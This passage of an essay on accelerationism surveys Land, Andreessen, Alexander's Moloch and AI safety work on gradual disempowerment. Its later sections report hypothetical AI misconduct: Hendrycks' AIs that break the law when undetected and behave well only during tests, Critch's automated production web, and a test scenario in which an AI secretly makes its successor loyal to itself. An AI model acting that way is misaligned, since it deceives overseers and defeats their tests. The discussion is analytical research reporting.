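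The second is comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one's time is limited. Andreessen says that in a free market this "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Suppose a translator does two pages an hour, and a machine does a page equally well for a penny. Nobody will pay her more than 2p an hour to translate. There may be other work that the machine's owner would rather leave to her, but Ricardo's principle doesn't imply that she can live on the pay. Horses remained useful for some jobs after the tractor arrived, but the number of horses and mules in America fell from more than 20 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960. Past machines usually took over part of a job and made people better at the rest. Andreessen's guarantee holds only if that continues,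 and he doesn't argue that it will.

He also writes that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths a delayed AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Delay does cause deaths when the thing delayed works, but it can also prevent them, and anyone counting the deaths should count both. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, where it caused severe deformities in thousands of babies.

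### Land's theory with a happier ending

Andreessen, Verdon and Land all think that accumulation feeds itself and that markets process information no single person has. Andreessen and Verdon both call the market a form of intelligence. But Land treats growth and destruction as one process, writing that "The auto-destruction of capitalism is what capitalism is", while Andreessen expects only the growth.

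E/acc is inconsistent about whether anyone can change capital's direction. Verdon writes of following the "will of the universe". Andreessen says the spiral never ends, but he also wants people to propel technology deliberately so that it doesn't stop, and he lists its enemies, from central planning to "tech ethics". Near the end he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says the future is open and we are all responsible for it. Land could not accept Deutsch's view, and it is hard to see why Andreessen lists enemies if nobody can stop the machine.

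All three think the process leads to machine intelligence, but they disagree about what happens to people. Andreessen wants 50 billion humans living with machines that serve them. Verdon and bayeslord have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and they expect attachment to the human form to look as quaint as the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. So e/acc offers two conflicting reasons not to resist. Andreessen's reason fails if the machines stop serving people, but Verdon's would still hold.

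Verdon's partial answer is that unconscious machines would lose out to conscious ones, so whatever replaced us would at least have experiences. He gives no evidence, and viruses do very well without consciousness. According to a commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Verdon does not expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. That makes such a world undesirable, but not less likely. The commenter thinks the real disagreement is over whether markets alone will make AI serve people. They do when customers can see the fault, since a company whose chatbot insults people will lose business. They don't when customers fail to notice the fault or when it hurts somebody else.

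Land's readers mostly dislike e/acc's optimistic version of his theory. In *The no-human future*, Lê says that "tech bros" misunderstand accelerationism as badly as terrorists do, because Land's philosophy was about human extinction. Xenogothic, a writer from the older accelerationist scene, dismisses e/acc in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) as "rubbish", a new label for faith in free markets. In *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, likewise sees a thin layer of philosophy over the industry's old impulses. The charge suits Andreessen better than Verdon, because Verdon's theory treats humanity as optional and few investors need a theory that does.

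Land has been friendlier to the movement. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), which Kritik Bakis reposted from *The New Yorker*, describes his delight at the AI companies he visited in San Francisco. He particularly admired a hedge fund's chief data officer who was working hard to replace himself with AI. But Land did not adopt Andreessen's promise. When Grimes asked him whether AI could serve human ends or would just eat the universe, he predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

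### Speeding up the defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, answered Andreessen a month later in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does serious harm, and points out that life expectancy rose far more over the past century than it dipped during wars and famines. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that trying to "maximize profit" will not by itself lead in the right direction. He pictures humanity with danger behind it and several paths ahead, some of them bad.

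He calls his programme d/acc, where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He would speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. He groups these into large-scale physical defence, protection against disease, computer security, and tools for judging what is true. He argues that frightened people accept a strong ruler when attack is easy, while easy defence lets small communities stay free, as Switzerland's mountains helped the Swiss to do.

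Clean indoor air is a good example. Suppose each person with a new virus infects 1.5 others, so that 100 cases become about 5,800 after ten rounds. If air filters and ultraviolet lamps prevent 40% of infections, each case leads to only 0.9 others, and 100 cases become 35. As with the microphone and loudspeaker, the filters and lamps bring the loop gain below one, even before anyone has identified the virus. But a café owner who buys a filter pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to people her customers would have met later. Cafés will therefore buy too few filters, which is the kind of gap Buterin means when he says the profit motive won't lead technology in the right direction.

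Land divides the world into the circuit and whatever slows it down. d/acc fits neither category, because it speeds up some technologies to make others less dangerous. Its weak point is that many tools serve both attack and defence. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, helps whichever side runs it first. Buterin seems to have recognised this problem, because in January 2025 he proposed an emergency brake as a last resort. AI chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies, and those bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. Nobody could authorise one chip without authorising them all, so the brake could not favour anyone. This proposal differs greatly from e/acc, and it depends on cooperation between governments, which Land thinks will fail.

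### Slogans, companies and money

By late 2023 Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles, which required no commitment. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted "You cannot out-accelerate me", but he had already told the Senate that he wanted to work with the government to prevent harm, so the post was a poor guide to his position. The founders' slogans also misled people about their views. The New Atlantis reports that Verdon and bayeslord repeatedly said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, and that Grimes warned them they were frightening people into asking for regulation.

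The movement's most direct product is Extropic, the company Verdon founded in 2022. It designs chips that use the random jitter of electrons for calculations involving chance, instead of suppressing it as ordinary chips do. In 2025 Extropic reported simulations in which its design produced simple images with about one ten-thousandth of the energy a graphics chip uses. Saving energy seems at odds with a philosophy that prizes energy use, unless more efficient computing increases demand so much that total energy use rises.

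Most of e/acc's documented political influence has come through a16z. The firm lobbied against a California bill that would have made the largest AI developers guard against catastrophes, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In July 2024 Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump, and they gave millions of dollars to help elect him. Lê credits donors close to e/acc with helping to return Trump to power. But the two men said they backed him mainly because of the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency and start-ups and its plan to tax unrealised gains, and investors with no philosophy might have done the same.

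Andreessen then played a senior role in Trump's transition, as d'Ancona notes, and Sriram Krishnan moved from a16z, where he was a partner, to the White House as an adviser on AI. On his first day back in office, Trump kept a promise in the Republican platform by revoking the Biden order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Lê also presents Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI data centres, as Trump returning a favour. But the companies behind it supply the money, and construction at the first site, in Texas, had begun before the election.

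The movement's allies have lost as well. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, even though a16z had wanted federal rules to override the states. The next month the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped back Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI companies. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Money and appointments on this scale matter more than any manifesto, and nobody has shown that the argument from thermodynamics changed a vote or regulation.

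Grimes, who has long drawn on accelerationist ideas in her music, now sounds more hesitant. Her song "We Appreciate Power" is about pledging allegiance to a computer, but in the article that Kritik Bakis reposted, she tells Land that she feels "an incredible urge to make it stop". In *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026), a June interview with the writer Michael Malice, Andreessen still argued that AI would expand what people can do rather than replace them.

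## Moloch: the reply that competition serves no one

Andreessen thinks competition serves people and Land thinks it serves capital, but Scott Alexander argued in July 2014 that it may serve nobody. His essay "Meditations on Moloch" takes its title from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* (1956), in which Moloch, a biblical god to whom parents sacrificed their children, stands for the prisons, factories and banks of modern America. Alexander asked who keeps such a system going if everyone in it hates it, and answered that no one does. He thought picturing the system as an agent helps people notice that it isn't one.

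### A thousand fish farms

Alexander calls such a situation a multipolar trap, in which competition forces everyone to give up something they all value. "Multipolar" means that power is divided among many parties and none can make rules for the rest. His main example comes from Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a piece he had written about five years earlier to argue with libertarians.

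A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. But each farm's waste lowers the profit of every farm, including its own, by $1 a month. With a thousand farms polluting, nobody earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700.

| Farms without a filter | Profit without a filter | Profit with a filter |
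|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 700 | $300 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

A farmer called Steve switches off his filter. He saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste, a gain of $299. The other 999 farmers each lose $1, so the farmers as a group are $700 worse off. Every other farmer would also gain $299 by switching off, however many filters are still running, so the filters go off one by one. Once more than 300 are off, even the farmers without filters earn less than when everyone had one. Steve now proposes a pact, but a farmer called Mike refuses to sign because he would rather be the only one without a filter, earning $999. Dividing the lake into private plots doesn't help either, since the waste drifts across the boundaries.

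Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and use force against anyone without a filter. A reliable fine of $300 would be enough, because it is $1 more than a farmer gains by cheating.

"Meditations on Moloch" lists fourteen traps, including this one. In another, rats on a crowided island give up art because the rats who spend all their time finding food have more young. In a third, a clothing manufacturer would like to pay his workers more but would lose his customers to rivals who didn't. Alexander sees one pattern in all of them, in which somebody gains an edge by sacrificing something everyone values, the others have to follow, and in the end everyone has lost it and nobody has an edge.

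Much of this agrees with Land, and the manufacturer is another example of what Marx called capital personified. But Land thinks capitalism has a destiny of its own, while Alexander finds the same mechanism in school admissions, scientific publishing and the US Congress.

### Why anything is left

If traps are so common, it is puzzling that people still have weekends and orchestras. Alexander gives four reasons.

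Excess resources are one restraint on competition. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to reach it have more food than they can eat, until others arrive and multiply. Alexander thinks the industrial age is a similar windfall, and he borrows Robin Hanson's phrase for it, the "dream time". Physical limits also restrain competition. A slave owner who doesn't let his slaves eat or sleep gets less work out of them, and a sect that wants to outbreed its neighbours is limited by the nine months each pregnancy takes.

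Companies win partly by pleasing people, which Alexander calls utility maximisation. An Ethiopian coffee plantation must sell coffee that Americans will drink and offer conditions that pickers will accept. Finally, people can coordinate through agreements that somebody enforces. Governments enforce them with laws, and students enforce them by shunning classmates who cheat.

Alexander expects technology to weaken all of these. A program that copied itself every hour would have more than 16 million copies after a day, each needing chips and electricity, so a windfall could vanish quickly. Machines also need no sleep, and if the plantation buys robots that pick coffee more cheaply, it no longer has to please the pickers, either as workers or as customers, since they will soon have no wages to spend. AI safety researchers later developed this into the idea of gradual disempowerment. Technology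 could make coordination easier by letting people organise online, but Alexander points out that it also improves propaganda and creates markets that no government can close. Coordination also requires the people enforcing a rule to be stronger than whoever breaks it, and a superintelligence might be stronger than everyone together.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that customers who cared about the pickers could buy coffee with a label certifying that people had picked it. Alexander's FAQ contains an answer, in which he imagines a firm whose million customers each pay it $100 a year, while its only rival charges $150. The firm makes an extra $10 million by doing something that all its customers detest. A customer who leaves pays $50 more and costs the firm $100, a loss too small for it to notice. About 100,000 customers would have to leave before the firm lost money, and each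 would do better to stay and let the others go. Fairtrade coffee has been on sale since 1988 and still has only a small share of the world market, roughly as this arithmetic would suggest.

### Obeying Gnon

Land calls the power that punishes the uncompetitive "Gnon", the initials of "Nature or Nature's God" read backwards, a play on a phrase in the American Declaration of Independence. The "or" lets atheists and believers both use the word for whatever reality enforces. According to Alexander, Land thinks that modern societies defy Gnon when they feed people who could not support themselves or let their culture decay, and that they will decline as a result.

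Alexander agrees that such a power exists and that ignoring it is dangerous, since a country that disbands its army may be invaded. But he argues that obeying it brings a society no lasting reward, because nobody is there to keep such a bargain. Rudyard Kipling warns in "The Gods of the Copybook Headings", a poem that Land likes, that "If you don't work you die", and Alexander replies that people who work die too. The rats who give up art gain an advantage only until all the others do the same. A weaver who accepts lower pay to compete with a machine keeps her job only until the machine gets cheaper.

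He concludes that Land understood almost everything but "missed the very last turn", the orthogonality thesis. A very capable process can still produce something worthless, such as a universe full of paper clips or an economy that runs with nobody conscious in it. He describes Land as "totally one hundred percent in favor of freeing Cthulhu", the monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories that will devour mankind when it wakes.

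The argument that competition serves no one is a good reply to anyone who recommends obedience for the sake of human beings, as many neoreactionaries and Andreessen do. It matters less to Land, who never expected competition to spare people. He and Alexander agree fairly closely about what competition will do to people, but disagree about whether anything it produces could be worth the loss.

### The gardener

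Alexander writes that "the opposite of a trap is a garden", and that a garden needs a gardener. He doubts that small gardens can last, because a country that protected its wages and arts would still have to compete with countries that didn't, and would have to spend more and more on defending itself. He therefore wants one gardener for everything, a superintelligence with human values. If machines improve themselves fast enough, he thinks, the first to do so will get far enough ahead to end all competition permanently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-maker at the top a singleton.

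Alexander knows this is dangerous, and says of central authority in general that "you risk Stalin". He is less careful about kings, whom he describes as standing outside every system because they have already won. Real kings have to keep their generals and officials loyal, as he had pointed out in the "Anti-Reactionary FAQ" nine months earlier. A superintelligence that needed no generals would not have this problem, but then nobody could correct it. If the planters and merchants of 1750 had built a gardener with their values, it might still be protecting slavery.

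Alexander could ask for a more modest gardener that only prevents new traps and leaves people free to change their minds about everything else. That would resemble the limited central government in his imaginary archipelago. But the gardener would still need enough power to stop any rival anywhere, and people would have to get its values right the first time.

The plan also creates its own trap. If the first superintelligence rules for ever, every laboratory wants to build it first, and a company that stops for six months to check its work loses ground to those that don't. The current AI race is somewhat like this. And if machine progress turns out to be gradual, several systems will arrive at about the same time, which Alexander considers the worst case.

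### Lakes without a king

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that the fish farmers fail because they have no way to punish whoever doesn't pay for a filter. Alexander solves this by appointing a king, but people have found other ways to punish those who don't pay.

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying how people share pastures, forests and fisheries, and won the Nobel prize in economics for it in 2009. One of her cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is Alanya, on the Turkish coast, where about a hundred fishermen had been fighting over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s they listed the places and began drawing lots for them each September. Every day each boat moves to the next place, so everyone gets a turn at the good ones. Nobody pays for inspectors, because a man whose turn has come at a good place will be there at dawn and notice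 a cheat. In Törbel, a Swiss village, a rule of 1517 allowed each family to graze only as many cows on the common pasture as it could feed through the winter.

Ostrom found that arrangements like these tend to last when it is clear who belongs, when the users make the rules and watch one another, and when punishments start small. She also recorded failures, such as in Bodrum, on the same coast, where the fishermen couldn't keep out newcomers with bigger boats and the profits disappeared. The lake in Alexander's story has clear boundaries and a fixed membership, so it resembles Alanya more than Bodrum. If each farm paid $10 a month toward testing the water at every outlet, all of them would still earn $690.

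Governments can fail at this as well. Cognitive Strain's *David Friedman's Answers to the Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2016) reproduces the libertarian economist's objection that individual rationality can fail to add up to group rationality inside a government just as it can in a market. Alexander's own real-life example supports this objection. He blames the collapse of the cod off Newfoundland on resistance to regulation, but Canada controlled those waters from 1977 and set a quota every year. Its scientists overestimated the number of fish, and when they corrected themselves in 1989, the government cut the quota by much less than they advised because voters' jobs depended on the fishery. It closed the fishery in 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their work.

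Alexander could answer that villagers can watch their neighbours but the world cannot, since there is no government above the governments. The best evidence against this comes from the ozone layer, which he lists among the problems that people acting separately can't solve. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that were destroying it and banned its members from trading in them with countries that stayed outside. This gave a country in Mike's position a reason to sign, because refusing now meant losing that trade. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, and output of the chemicals has fallen by about 99%. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that somebody was making one of them again. Others traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

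Ozone was an easy case, though, because there were only a few large manufacturers and they soon had substitutes to sell. Arms control has gone less smoothly. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, largely because Washington and Moscow agreed to limits that each could verify. But the last treaty limiting their long-range weapons expired in February 2026. The Nintil blogger judged that countries were moving away from arms races, but military spending has since risen year after year. So rivals with no ruler above them may stop coordinating, but they can sometimes keep it up for decades, which is more than Alexander's argument for a gardener allows.

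### Fourteen problems under one name

The Nintil blogger's more basic complaint is that Alexander is "mixing different problems". The fish farmers all want clean water, but they can't trust one another. Nobody wants cancer either, but cancer cells don't make choices, so no agreement could help them. Alexander says no one defends subsidies to big companies on principle, but the companies that receive them are happy to have them, so a voter who wants to end them faces an opponent rather than a coordination problem. Some clothing manufacturers may be unable to pay workers more, but others may not care, and it would take a law, a strike or customers who object to make them raise wages.

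Alexander's most extreme example also looks weak. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help to kill anyone who refuses or complains. Everyone hates the rule but obeys for fear of the others. The blogger replies that someone would eventually tell her family at dinner that the rule was absurd. They wouldn't kill her, they would learn that they all agreed, and the news would spread from one household to another. East Germany ended a little like this. On 9 October 1989 some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig and saw how many they were, and the police didn't shoot. But by then the state had lasted forty years, and its informers had been present in many homes.

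Real people are also less selfish than the farmers in the story. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange had women in a German prison play it once, for coffee or cigarettes. About 56% cooperated, compared with 37% of a group of students. Most dealings also happen more than once. If the other farmers would all switch off their filters in response, Steve would gain $299 in the first month and lose $700 in every month after that. This threat would also punish 999 innocent people, so a fine aimed at Steve works better.

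The blogger also argues that races to the bottom are rarer than people say, and cites research that found none in pollution control. Corporate tax is a better example for Alexander. The average rate among rich countries fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24%, as governments competed for companies. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum of 15%, and this January they exempted American multinationals from most of it. Still, the average rate has stopped falling and is far above zero.

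These criticisms don't refute the fish-farm story, but they undermine the inference from the fourteen stories to a single force that only a single ruler could defeat, because many of the problems have their own remedies, most of them much easier to achieve than a superintelligence.

### Land's side of the quarrel

Land's answer is spread over posts on his blog, some of them older than Alexander's essay. In "Hell-Baked" he grants that competition is horrific but draws the opposite conclusion from Alexander's. He argues that natural selection killed most of what it produced but also produced eyes, brains and the capacity for love, so "everything of value has been built in Hell". He also writes that "Malthusian relaxation is the whole of mercy", which is close to Alexander's point about the whale, but he thinks a species no longer under pressure decays.

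Where a thing came from doesn't settle how people should go on making it. Surgeons learned to rebuild faces during the First World War, but that is no reason to fight another war to improve plastic surgery. The past two centuries also count against Land, because invention is faster than ever while the pressure on survival is lower than ever. In 1800 more than four in ten children died before they were five, compared with fewer than one in twenty-five today. Companies did take over the competing, as Land could reply, but when a company goes bankrupt its engineers find other jobs, which suggests that designs can be selected without people dying.

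Land would also deny that a gardener could stay outside the contest. "Hell-Baked" defines his position as the view that Darwinian processes "have no limits relative to us", so any ruler, human or machine, will have rivals or will grow them inside itself. Alexander's own example of cancer makes this hard to dismiss. In "Against Orthogonality", a 2013 post that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land also rejects the orthogonality thesis, which he supposedly overlooked. He denies that values stand above intelligence and direct it. If he is right, a superintelligence would not stay devoted to human values, and Alexander's plan would fail even without competition.

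### What a trap lacks

An agent that is blocked from its goal looks for another way to reach it. A chess player who loses his queen keeps trying to win with the pieces he has left. In the fish farmers' trap, however, a $300 fine ends the pollution, and nothing then searches for another way to dirty the lake. A farmer might try to run his filter only when the inspector is due, much as Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that cleaned up the exhaust during official tests. He would be doing this for his $299 and would be happy for the water to stay clean, though from a distance the system itself can look cunning.

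Competitive traps also lead to different outcomes depending on the contest. Fish farms end up with dirty water, rival states with missiles, and students with more degrees than their jobs require. Some contests do push toward machine intelligence, as when firms automate because their competitors have. Land's theory needs that push to prevail over all the others, and Alexander's mechanism gives no reason to expect that it will.

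Alexander supports part of the claim that the process has a direction no participant chose or can change. None of the thousand farmers chose a dead lake, and none can save it alone, but they can save it together, just as the fishermen of Alanya and the signatories of the Montreal Protocol solved similar problems together. He gives no support to the claim that there are no good grounds to resist, because a trap leaves people worse off by their own standards, and each farmer would gain $700 a month if they all escaped it.

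## What AI safety researchers took over: economies that stop needing people

Alexander's coffee plantation, where robots pick the coffee and the former pickers can no longer afford it, resembles a future that AI safety researchers have described in much more detail. That future also resembles Land's picture of people as capital's temporary host, but the researchers want to prevent it, and most of them arrived at the idea independently of Land.

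### A Disneyland with no children

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the phrase "a Disneyland with no children" for an imagined society that contains structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but no conscious beings.

Bostrom considered digital minds that compete for work. Suppose a company runs a complete copy of an accountant's mind and sells its services. A rival does the sums with a specialised program that has no experiences, and charges less. To compete, the company replaces the copy's arithmetic with a similar program, and later replaces its memory and its judgement of clients too. The accounts are still correct, but no conscious mind produces them. Bostrom thought this could happen, though not that it must, because a mind built like ours may be the most efficient kind only within the limits of a brain. He concluded that nobody can count on competition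 to preserve such minds.

Alexander quoted the passage in his essay on Moloch. Land had no obvious influence on Bostrom, who was drawing on evolutionary theory and Hanson's economics. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2002 paper in which Bostrom already listed the erosion of human values by "evolutionary development" among the ways humanity could fail.

### The production web

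Alexander wrote at the start of his essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016) that it was "inspired by" Land, whom he worried he might be misinterpreting. The essay describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because they cost less. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry materials to other automated companies. Each decision makes money, but by the end the company does nothing that any person wants.

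In his simplest version, one company makes mining robots out of steel and another uses the robots to produce steel. If a robot takes ten tonnes of steel to make and produces thirty before it wears out, each robot yields enough steel for three new ones. Starting from one robot, there are 59,049 after ten rounds, even if consumers have bought nothing made from the steel.

Alexander thought nobody would have a reason to finance a loop that serves no one, because the first companies had to sell to people and later ones sold to those companies. In his view, such a loop could arise only by accident or through a long chain of suppliers. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and a household, and each delivers 99% of what the next one wants, only about 37% of the mine's effort ends up serving the household.

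The AI researcher Andrew Critch turned the idea into a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads to almost every industry.

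The most automated companies negotiate fastest and start to trade mainly with one another. Some supply materials, buildings or power, and others have robots that can make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run without buying from anyone outside it. One company produces a version of the software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years most companies in the web have replaced all their staff, who receive generous retirement packages.

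People are pleased at first, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. That also makes the web hard to challenge in court, since American competition cases depend mainly on whether consumers have suffered. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. By the time people agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until people die out.

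Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves and governments that demand reports. In the last version, some countries relax their rules to attract the web's companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries follow them or fall behind. Each version ends the same way. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and he catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. He calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that carries on whoever performs each step.

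This is close to Land's closing circuit, including the self-improving software, with rivalry between countries playing the role that Land gives to a patchwork of small states. But Critch declines to call the process an agent, because he thinks the label would cause more confusion than it is worth. He mentions Alexander's "ascended economy" as an earlier success of the same kind of thinking, so any influence from Land reached him second-hand. His approach comes from research on systems in which many programs interact.

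Critch wrote all three versions to end in the same place, so they are less independent than they look. They show that different orders of events can lead to disaster, but not that every order does. Disaster also requires governments to miss every chance to act while the web is small enough to switch off.

### Selection without biology

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, applies Darwin's theory to AI. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Web browsers meet all three. Developers built new versions from old ones, users preferred some to others, and Microsoft eventually gave up Internet Explorer for a browser based on the same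 code as Google's Chrome.

AI systems also meet the conditions for natural selection. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects to go undetected. It will therefore sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. If 1% of AIs are of this kind, and companies make 50% more copies of them than of other AIs in each generation, they will be the majority after twelve generations. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

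Hendrycks's argument has two premises, that selection of this kind tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may come to dominate AI development. The second is weaker, because people choose which AIs to copy, as farmers choose which dogs to breed, and farmers have bred dogs that are gentle with sheep. Hendrycks replies that people can select only against what they notice. Societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations, and this has partly favoured people who can behave well while others are watching. An AI that behaves well only during tests would pass them, which is a good reason to distrust tests. But developers, unlike farmers, can also study the internal workings of what they select, and Hendrycks recommends research on doing so.

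He cites biologists and economists and argues against other AI researchers. His conclusion overlaps with Land's because both drew on Darwin.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues asked why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. Their answer is partly that people influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more importantly that the institutions have never been able to do without people. Their account can be read as a list of things that institutions need.

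Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. Most people have money because companies need their labour, and spending that money lets them influence what companies make. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and most of that influence.

Culture has depended on people to spread it, so an idea that harms its followers usually ends up with few of them. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the 1840s and have only a handful today. If machines write a creed's pamphlets and other machines pass them on, the creed can keep spreading while its human followers die out.

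Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a country's schools cost £20 billion a year and their former pupils pay £30 billion more in tax as a result. The government then has a financial reason to keep the schools open, even if it doesn't care about the children. If machines take over nine-tenths of the former pupils' work, the extra tax falls to £3 billion, and closing the schools would save £17 billion a year. Some oil-rich states already depend little on their citizens' taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues note that these states tend to listen to their citizens less. A government with an army of machines would also not have to worry that its soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

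In this account, one institution may not be able to make up for the failure of another. If wages disappeared and the government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government for everything, while it would no longer depend on them. Companies would meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence elections and public opinion. Nobody plots to seize power, and each AI may do exactly what its owner asks.

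The paper's survey of earlier work includes Bostrom, Alexander, Critch and Hendrycks, but not Land. Most of its argument about the state comes from historians and political scientists such as Charles Tilly, who thought European rulers became more responsive because they needed their subjects' taxes and service.

### Who would lose control

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that people without wages can still own things. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital, who can have AIs invest it for them. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them. Davidson expected extreme inequality, because only a small fraction of people own much capital, but he didn't see how the richest and most powerful would lose control. He argued that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would see the danger coming if they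 had truthful AI advisers, and that they are few enough to make a deal. He guessed that everyone losing power while AI did as its owners wished was about ten times less likely than a small group seizing control or AI turning against its makers.

Defenders of the paper answer that property lasts only as long as a state enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives on dividends has nothing once she loses her shares. They also doubt that holding an office means holding power. Britain's tax authority collects money in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. The example shows that an institution can keep using a ruler's name long after it has stopped obeying him. It works less well as a model of gradual loss, since Charles I lost his power in a civil war and James II fled from an invading army.

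The two forecasts are much the same for most of humanity and differ mainly on whether a few hundred people would keep the influence that everyone else lost. Davidson's more useful point is that a slow danger gives people time to notice it and respond.

The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička presses that point in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He complains that scenarios like this one contain only positive feedback and that nobody in them organises against the change. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and regulation, but mostly as things that AI will weaken. Jedlička expects movements and counter-movements, and countries that adopt AI at very different speeds. He calls an abrupt break of this kind a "social singularity", and thinks that expecting superhuman machines could be enough to cause one. A forecast that leaves out opposition is incomplete, even though opposition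 might fail, as the machine-breakers of the 1810s did.

### The word from Warwick

Expectations about AI may also affect how it behaves. AI safety writers describe this worry with a word borrowed from the Warwick group, "hyperstition", which means an idea that helps make itself real. Alexander used the word in 2025 when he awarded a small grant to a man who planned to produce about five thousand novels in which AI behaves well.

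A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. Developers then ask it to continue a conversation as an AI assistant, and it predicts what such an assistant would do. Much of what people have written about AI is science fiction in which the machine lies or refuses to be switched off, or safety research that warns of the same behaviour. A model trained on this text might predict that an AI assistant would behave that way, and so do the same itself.

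Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The researchers trained one model on ordinary text. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the total. For the other two, they added invented articles, stories and lectures to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the training data. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

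The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers kept situations like the other 1,503 out of the documents, so that a model could not do well on those questions by remembering what it had read. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the harmful action.

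| What the model read | Situations covered by the invented texts | Held-out situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text without AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing between two options would choose the harmful one half the time, so the first model had only a slight preference for good behaviour. It would be an exaggeration to say that science fiction had made it evil. The invented stories about bad AIs had little effect, and none on the held-out questions. But removing talk of AI nearly halved the harmful choices on those questions, which is good evidence that ordinary writing about AI has some effect. Stories about good AIs had a much larger effect.

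Before releasing a model, companies train it further to make it helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training and, in one test, an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. Even the model that had read extra stories about bad AIs did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. If so, warnings about AI are less dangerous than the simple version of the worry implies.

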